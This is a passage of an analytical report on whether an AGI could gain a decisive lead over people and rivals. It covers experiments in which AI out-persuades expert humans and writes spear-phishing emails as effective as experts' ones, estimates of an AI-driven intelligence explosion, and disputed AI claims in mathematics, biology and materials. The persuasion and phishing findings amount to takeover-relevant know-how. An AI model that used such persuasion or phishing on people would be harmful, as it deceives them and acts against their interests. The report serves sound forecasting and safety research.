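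The other prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The largest relevant test is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments, with 6,923 participants, compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader in text conversations. Participants were not told which kind of persuader they were talking to.

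In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

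| Persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last comparison uses only the experiment that included the coached debaters. Their coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made 54 per cent more factual claims afterwards, but the gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual beat the AI's average by more than luck would explain.

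The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. So speed mattered a great deal at a task where Narayanan and Kapoor had expected people to be near the limit already.

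The experimenters also disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could send AI-written text, so the experiment compared AI with people working without it. A canvasser who pasted in the AI's replies would presumably have matched the AI without adding anything.

People can agree with a policy without giving anything up, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether people can be persuaded to act against their own interests. The fourth experiment came somewhat closer to testing this. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

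Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected similar evidence from an earlier study, in which an AI asked people to give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. By that standard, the £1 experiment doesn't test their prediction either. But it does weaken their reasoning, since trained persuaders who were near the limit couldn't have lost by so much. Participants were also very poor at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones. People who can't recognise a false claim can presumably also be misled about what is in their interest.

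Phishing emails, which are meant to get people to click on a harmful link, are a more direct test. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 101 people were sent harmless imitations. Generic emails got 12 per cent of recipients to click, those written by human experts 54 per cent, those written by AI 54 per cent, and those written by AI with a person's help 56 per cent. With about 25 people in each group, the last three figures are effectively the same, so the AI matched the experts without beating them, and the person's help added almost nothing. This is consistent with the prediction, but the models tested are now more than two years behind the best.

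Persuasion also fades, which limits what an AGI could do with it. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned the participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This would not matter for an AI that needed only one click or one payment, but an AI that needed lasting political support would have to keep talking to people.

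### Comparing AI with the people of 2010

If human performance includes everything people can do with their technology, it rises whenever AI improves. In the extreme case that Genewein and colleagues describe, people could reach a superintelligent level at any task by building a superintelligence and asking it to do the task, so no AI would ever count as superhuman.

They avoid the problem by fixing the date of the technology. To count as superintelligent, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the tools and knowledge of 2010. It must also be at least ten times as fast, so with 30,000 experts it has to beat 300,000 person-years of work within a year. It must do this in virtually every field people care about. Ten years wouldn't be enough for the experts to build a superintelligence first.

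Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once it performs equally well with and without help from a large group of people, the point where h reaches zero. They thought this might be a much higher standard, because people with AI may keep improving for a long time. They also worried that readers would take it to mean people no longer had any role, even though someone would still have to decide which results were worth having.

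Comparing AI with people using the technology of 2010 makes it possible to say whether AI has become superintelligent, but an AGI's rivals will have newer technology. DeepMind's AlphaFold arguably passed this test for one task, predicting protein shapes. Its database holds over a thousand times as many shapes as laboratories had measured in about half a century, though the laboratories' were usually more accurate. The database is free, so DeepMind's rivals can use it too.

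## How far AI has sped up its own improvement, 2025–2026

A company can keep private an AI that improves AI, unlike AlphaFold's predictions, which anyone can use. A small lead might then grow into a large one, depending mainly on the returns parameter r. Once AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, progress can keep speeding up only if r is above 1.

### Estimates of the returns to research

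*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives recent estimates. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the methods behind modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They also include Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who argued in 2025 that better software alone might be enough for an intelligence explosion.

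Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill compared growth in the number of people publishing papers with the rate of software improvement in three branches of AI. The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the data are limited. The likely range lies wholly above 1 in only one branch, and in another it runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

Chan and colleagues then calculate how fast software would improve if AI did all the research, r stayed at the average of these estimates and nothing else slowed progress. Software efficiency has recently been doubling about every 4.5 months. In their calculation, each further doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, so after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as now.

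The estimates behind this calculation imply that twice as many researchers working at once make progress 2.6 times as fast, which looks too high because researchers often duplicate each other's work. If twice as many get only twice as much done and r stays the same, the calculation still predicts an explosion, but each doubling takes 82 per cent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

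A more serious problem is that computing power grew very quickly during the years the estimates cover. Some software improvements help much only when there is a lot of computing power. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is far better than older designs in large models but only somewhat better in small ones. If researchers credit software with gains that also needed more chips, their estimate of r will be too high for a world in which the number of chips stays fixed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this but also give reasons why r might be too low, one being that most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training.

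If AI could do research as well as human experts, OpenAI could run millions of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that the company's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 on a research task of up to eight hours. That is enough for 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes that OpenAI would stop serving customers and that an expert AI would need no more computing power than today's models.

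### Whether computing power limits AI research

These millions of AI researchers would also need chips for experiments, because the usual way to test an idea is to train a model with it. How much a shortage of chips would hold them back depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, companies use 2 per cent more computing power per researcher when researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing.

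A common formula for combining the two is

pace of research = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here K is computing power, L is research labour, and both start at 1. Suppose a company gets 100 times as much labour but has the same computing power. If σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and the pace becomes (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30 times what it was. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the pace becomes 1 ÷ (½ + ½ ÷ 100), or 1.98 times what it was, and even unlimited labour could only double it.

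| Elasticity σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times the pace | 2,550 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so they checked how far the companies increased their computing power per employee in response. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labour could replace computing power very easily. When they instead counted how many experiments nearly as big as its largest models each company could run, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero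 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The results disagree because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing as it got cheaper, which suggests that computing can easily replace researchers. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment close to their size became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

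The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The second version therefore assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90 per cent of its research computing and final training runs only 10.

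Whitfill and Wu show that r above 1 is enough for an explosion only if σ is also above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be multiplied by labour's share of research. That share may be about a third, since by one estimate researchers' pay has made up a third of the cost of training models. If the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 describe the return to research as a whole, multiplying them by a third gives 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for an explosion. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone could have produced one, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

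In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that σ is probably close to 1 in AI research, even though it is often lower elsewhere. A typical estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. If that applied to AI research, progress could reach only about five or six times today's pace, no matter how many superintelligent researchers worked on it. Davidson finds any limit below ten times implausible. Factory studies usually cover cases where the ratio of workers to machines varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

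Davidson also points out that better software lets each experiment use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. A sceptic can reply that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress didn't slow over the previous ten years, even though the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. That is a good answer, although the number of researchers was also growing fast and may have made up for the shortage of experiments.

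One commenter thought the formula was unsuitable because it treats labour and computing power alike and assumes that the two are in balance at the start, whatever their starting amounts. With a low σ, it therefore implies that a company with today's researchers but just one man with an abacus for computing power could speed up only about fourfold if it got modern chips. The objection seems right, so the limits in the table are only as reliable as the guess that today's companies have about the right mix of chips and people.

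Davidson eventually estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance that AI could make software 100,000 times as efficient within a year without more hardware. He stressed that he had put his argument together quickly and might change his mind.

### What companies and outside researchers have measured

AI companies themselves publish most of the evidence on what AI contributes to AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) stated that AI was speeding up the company's work but that fully autonomous self-improvement was "not there yet". By then its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code in Anthropic's products and research, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

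Lines of code are a weak measure of how much research gets done, because an AI may write more code than a person would for the same job, and somebody has to check it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the new constraint at Anthropic.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure closer to research itself, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" with people supervising only at a high level. This share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. (Chan and colleagues give 1 per cent and date it to March.) However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the measure does not show whether people would have thought the work worth doing without a cheap AI to do it.

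Tests with a fixed task avoid that problem. Anthropic asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, and the speedup they achieve has risen from about 3 times to about 52 times. It has also compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. AI does much worse at finding out why something has gone wrong. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

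OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. In July, OpenAI had reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth shows how much OpenAI values the help, since it could have used the same chips for experiments, but it doesn't measure what the company gets in return.

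In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues independently tested AI agents on open-ended research. They gave the agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, and the agents managed all the engineering. But the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both of the AI's versions. Two papers are a tiny sample, and people may be hard on a rival to their own work. Chan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review, though only at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower. Together these results suggest that AI has become good at carrying out research sooner than at judging what makes research worthwhile.

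In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive by early 2026. Anthropic's staff, also surveyed, estimated that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive. We have good reason to distrust such estimates. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved enormously since, but people may be no better at judging how much AI speeds up their own work.

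Anthropic also looked for an effect on the overall pace of AI progress, and reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

### Why so much automation has changed so little

A company can hand over most of its coding to AI and still make progress only slightly faster. Suppose coding used to take 40 per cent of a researcher's time and AI has made it eight times as fast. The bottleneck formula from earlier gives 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 8), so the researcher gets about 1.54 times as much done. But research also depends on computing power. If researchers' labour counts for a third, computing power for the rest, and σ is 1, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of the cube root of 1.54, making it about 15 per cent faster.

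The same formula helps to explain a dispute about the fourfold gain at Anthropic. The company estimated that productivity would have to rise roughly 40-fold, about ten times the gain it observed, to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fivefold speed-up of researchers' work would be enough. Anthropic's figure implies that labour counts for only 19 per cent of research, and Redwood's implies 43 per cent. A labour share of a third would require an eightfold gain. If Redwood is right, a fourfold gain would already have made progress much faster, so the lack of any visible doubling is some evidence that the real gain is smaller.

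Large improvements to one part of a system can also have little effect on the whole. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose training involves two processes, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose that each process uses half of the computation. If AI makes one process 3 times as efficient, the whole becomes 1.5 times as efficient. If AI makes it 52 times as efficient, the whole becomes only 1.96 times as efficient, and the limit is 2. Cunningham and colleagues expect this pattern to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process too.

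They expect AI to help most where it can easily check its own results, as when it makes existing code run faster. Some of that work can bring only limited gains. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double in speed. A better design for a whole model is harder to check because its advantage may not show until somebody trains a large model with it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models AI research tasks as complements, so progress on some can't fully make up for a lack of progress on others. It distinguishes efficiency gains, which get more AI work out of the same chips, from capability gains, which let AI take over tasks that only people could do before. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, unlimited AI labour can make the whole at most ten times as fast. Raising that limit to 20 times requires AI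 to take over half of the remaining tenth, which more copies of the same AI can't do. The estimates of r don't separate the two kinds of gain, and nobody has measured how quickly the human share shrinks as AI improves. The paper doesn't model shortages of computing power for experiments or training, so its conditions for an intelligence explosion are, if anything, too easy to meet.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

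Cunningham and colleagues asked how much a better model has to speed up research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so twice the research effort gives about twice the efficiency.
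2. Twice the efficiency has about the same effect as twice the computing power in training, which adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.
3. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points have to double research effort again.
4. This requires a gain of about 15 per cent in research productivity for every point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, the gain is 9 per cent per point. Productivity would have to have risen about ninefold for the gain to reach 15 per cent.

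They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only people's work, and research needs chips too. If labour counts for a third of research, the 9 per cent falls to about 3 per cent.

The requirement of 15 per cent is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of the yearly improvement in software efficiency. For initial training, one study found 1.5-fold in small models and 2.5-fold in the largest, while another estimate for the whole process is tenfold. If the improvement is tenfold and research effort grows at the same rate as before, the requirement drops to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. If it is 2.5-fold, the requirement rises to about 18 per cent. Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends as much on a disputed estimate of past progress as on what AI is doing now.

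An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the gain was twofold five points ago and is fourfold now, the latest models have added about 15 per cent per point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They add that revenue could help sustain it, because better models earn more money, which buys more chips. This loop is slower, since chips and data centres take time to build, but it is clearly at work already.

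Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, from September 2026, he concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped getting better at the company's real research tasks. If he is right, AI's share of the work is growing more because people are using it more widely than because it is getting better at research. One company's tests can't show that the whole field has stalled, but they resemble actual AI research more closely than general benchmarks do.

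AI models' benchmark scores began to rise faster, but the timing doesn't suggest that AI caused this. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Epoch AI dates the faster trend to early 2024, about a year before Anthropic launched its coding agent. He thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a lot.

Chan and colleagues accept Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the threshold hasn't been reached, but think newer systems are probably getting close to it. They consider an explosion possible but not certain. They describe the evidence on computing power as mixed, and they know of no direct evidence on how far slow processes would hold research back. The main example of a slow process is training, which can take three months or more for a single model. When doublings take less than a month, as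 they do near the end of their 17-month calculation, a company could no longer train each new model from scratch and would have to keep improving an existing one or find a way to train much faster.

In a survey METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Those forecasts predate nearly all the measurements above. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028, but that is a different question, because an AI could do all of the research and still make slower and slower progress.

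*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for how much companies spend on running AI to do research, although this spending is one of the main things they would need to know.

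If AI progress accelerates as Chan and colleagues calculate, a lead would grow greatly. They cite an estimate that the best models anyone can download are about four months behind the best private ones. At today's pace, a rival four months behind has software a little over half as efficient as the leader's. If the rival followed the same path and stayed four months behind, the leader's software would be more than 20 times as efficient as the rival's by the time the leader was progressing ten times as fast as now. A rival that could copy the leader's methods or steal its model would be much closer. At that point the leader would be ahead only in AI software, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI could get better very quickly at developing AI software without improving nearly as much at anything else.

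## What AI systems have designed, 2025–2026

AI systems have also produced results outside AI research, from pure mathematics to biology. These results vary widely in how far they go beyond what people had already done. Some are better solutions to known problems, such as a faster way to do a known calculation. Others are new components for a known technology, such as a material or a drug. A new kind of technology would go further, because it would work on a principle nobody had used before, as the first transistor and the first laser did. An AGI could also surprise its rivals most easily with a new kind of technology, because they are usually already looking for better solutions and components.

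### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs by trial and error. People supply a working program and a second program that scores it. A language model proposes changes, AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers), a kind of calculation that takes up much of an AI chip's time. The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications, Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve's takes 48. The new method also works when each entry is itself a matrix, so the saving grows with the size of the matrices. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, it takes about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Anyone can check this kind of result by multiplying out the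 formulas.

Readers soon pointed out that in 1970 Abraham Waksman had published a method that used 46 multiplications. But Waksman's method requires a × b to equal b × a, which is true of ordinary numbers but not of matrices, so its saving doesn't compound when larger matrices are split into blocks. DeepMind's claim is therefore correct, but narrower than many people thought. AlphaEvolve's method used complex numbers, and within weeks French mathematicians had published a method that also took 48 multiplications but didn't need complex numbers.

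Google got more practical value from less famous results. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in the company's data centres, using a simulator that engineers had built from past workloads. Google says it had used the rule for over a year before announcing it, and that the rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also found a way to run one piece of the training code for Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. Nobody outside Google has checked these figures.

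AlphaEvolve's contribution to chips comes closest to a new component. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google's chip designers checked the change and included it in a forthcoming chip. But DeepMind acknowledged that the standard design software, which runs later in the process, had independently found the same improvement, so the chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

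### Open problems in mathematics

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had only found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a website of Erdős's problems, had listed them as open because he didn't know of those solutions.

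Within a year, AI was solving problems that really were open. Quanta Magazine reports that one solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. But AI companies chose which successes to announce, so nobody could tell how often their systems failed.

Adamczewski and Bloom ran a fairer test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and would each merit a paper in a leading journal if a person solved them. An AI had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It had one attempt, a budget of $300, 72 hours and an offline library of 476,000 papers. People supplied the questions and approved their formal statements, and the AI had to do the rest alone.

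GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, one in about 15 hours and the other in about 16. The other four models solved none. The whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, which cost more than $220,000 in total.

One of these extra solutions settled a question Erdős began working on in 1931. Suppose we want n positive whole numbers such that no two selections from them have the same total. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) work, and the largest is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. People had found sets where it was about 0.22 of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes if n is large enough, but the proof doesn't show how large n must be.

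Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small variation on existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell whether a proof contains an important new idea. They also note that the test measures how well AI answers questions, but finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

The test may underestimate AI too, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an 18-page AI proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

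By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### How much of the mathematics has been checked

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

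It is less clear what people contributed, because OpenAI didn't publish its prompts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suspected that the model had posed them. If so, the AI did more of the research than in the Erdős test. OpenAI did not comment on this.

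The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the manuscripts, some of which are barely readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

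Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he thought only seven were relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some serious errors.

Even when a proof passes the computer's check, a person has to confirm that it proves the advertised claim. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem by a different argument.

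OpenAI and Anthropic made more claims in October and November. The table shows how far anyone had checked the main ones by early December.

| Claim | Who and when | Computer check | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case of Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, September | Passed, but doesn't match the paper | Still under way |
| 372 families of results | OpenAI, October | About 42% of main results | Three manuscripts withdrawn, at least 14 revised |
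| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI and Anthropic, October | Lean version published by OpenAI | Three specialists checking OpenAI's proof |
| Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound | OpenAI, October | Proof not released | Five physicists reading its 1,147 pages |
| VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem | OpenAI and Anthropic, November | Lean versions from both, with Anthropic's passed by three separate checkers | None documented |
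| The exact limit on fast matrix multiplication | OpenAI, November | Covers a narrower statement | None announced |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns puzzles in which someone must set many yes-or-no switches to satisfy a long list of conditions. It implies that the work needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with the number of switches. Inc. Russia reports that two of the three specialists checking OpenAI's disproof, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. On 3 December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described the result as a claim.

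These results are also evidence about how far apart the leading companies are. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that the two companies proved VP ≠ VNP independently and published their proofs on the same day. Neither company therefore gained a lead by solving a problem that people had failed to solve for 47 years. The timing shows that a rival could produce its own proof before the other company had published one. It doesn't prove that both finished at the same time, since one may have held its proof back or heard that the other had succeeded.

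Falling costs should let others catch up too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem alleged that OpenAI used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing to solve it. OpenAI denies using their ideas. If the $15 million figure is right and costs keep falling at that rate, the same computation would cost less than $4,000 after six years.

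The matrix multiplication claim would also limit how efficiently any AGI could multiply matrices. The work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows as n raised to some power, which is 3 for the school method and about 2.81 for Strassen's. By 2024 mathematicians had lowered it to 2.371, and many hoped it could approach 2. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that OpenAI's manuscript puts the lowest possible power at exactly 2.25. If that is right, even a superintelligence could not get below 2.25 with ordinary arithmetic. The proof doesn't include a faster program for today's chips.

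### The enzyme that a Copenhagen group had studied

Anthropic opened a biology laboratory in 2026 and announced its first discovery on 23 September. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude, working "with only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. (CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.)

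About 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for closer study. One copy noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have such a gene beside a gene for an unknown protein and a series of short DNA repeats. Anthropic thinks an expert would have needed weeks or months for this search. Its scientists then did the laboratory experiments, which suggested the system might be programmable, like CRISPR. The system's function is still unknown, and no other scientists had reviewed the paper when Anthropic released it.

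Days later, Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work.

Dated notes and files from Copenhagen could show whether Mestre's team found the system first, but it is much harder to establish whether Claude relied on that team's work. A chatbot doesn't normally carry what one user tells it into another user's conversation, so the Copenhagen findings could have reached the search only if Anthropic had trained a later model on those conversations or its staff had learned of them some other way. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the training data and the full record of the search.

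Claude started from earlier human work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of one system. Even if Claude did so without help from the Copenhagen team, the finding gave Anthropic little or no lead, because that team already knew of the system. A Stanford group had also independently described a comparable one. On the evidence so far, Claude's clearest contribution was speed.

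Claude found the system in nature rather than designing it. The system could become a new gene-editing component if it turns out to do something useful. Researchers first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987 and didn't turn CRISPR into an editing tool until 2012.

### A new material that chemists had made in 1972

Materials science has had a similar dispute. In January 2025 Microsoft published MatterGen, a model trained on about 600,000 crystal structures to generate new ones with a requested property. Microsoft's researchers requested a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals. A team in Shenzhen then made one of the candidates, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and measured 169 gigapascals, which is fairly close for a material that a program designed to order.

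But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued later that year that the material was not new. MatterGen had proposed a crystal in which the tantalum and chromium atoms alternate in a fixed pattern, but the Shenzhen team made one in which they are mixed at random. Chemists had reported that disordered compound in 1972, and it was in MatterGen's training data.

The same confusion had affected an automated laboratory at Berkeley. In 2023 its operators reported that robots had made 41 new materials in 17 days, from a list of 58 that computers had predicted to be stable. AI chose the recipes and interpreted the X-ray measurements. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists reanalysed the data and concluded the laboratory hadn't made any new materials. The software had misread some of the measurements, and many of the products were known compounds with their atoms mixed at random. The robots could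 evidently mix and heat powders quickly, but the automated analysis was too unreliable to identify what they had made.

Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease, is a better example of a new component. Insilico Medicine's AI identified the protein to target and designed candidate molecules, which chemists then made and tested. In a 71-patient trial published in 2025, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by about 20 on a placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so larger trials are needed to show whether the drug works.

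### Why the proofs came faster than the physical inventions

Insilico started its project in 2019 and took about six years to get from choosing a target to this first evidence that the drug helps. Astra took 16 hours to prove an Erdős conjecture and write the proof in a form that a computer could check. Part of the difference is that a failed proof uses only computing time, so a company can try thousands of problems and keep the successes. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) estimates that finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. Drug developers also discard most candidates, but each one takes months of laboratory work.

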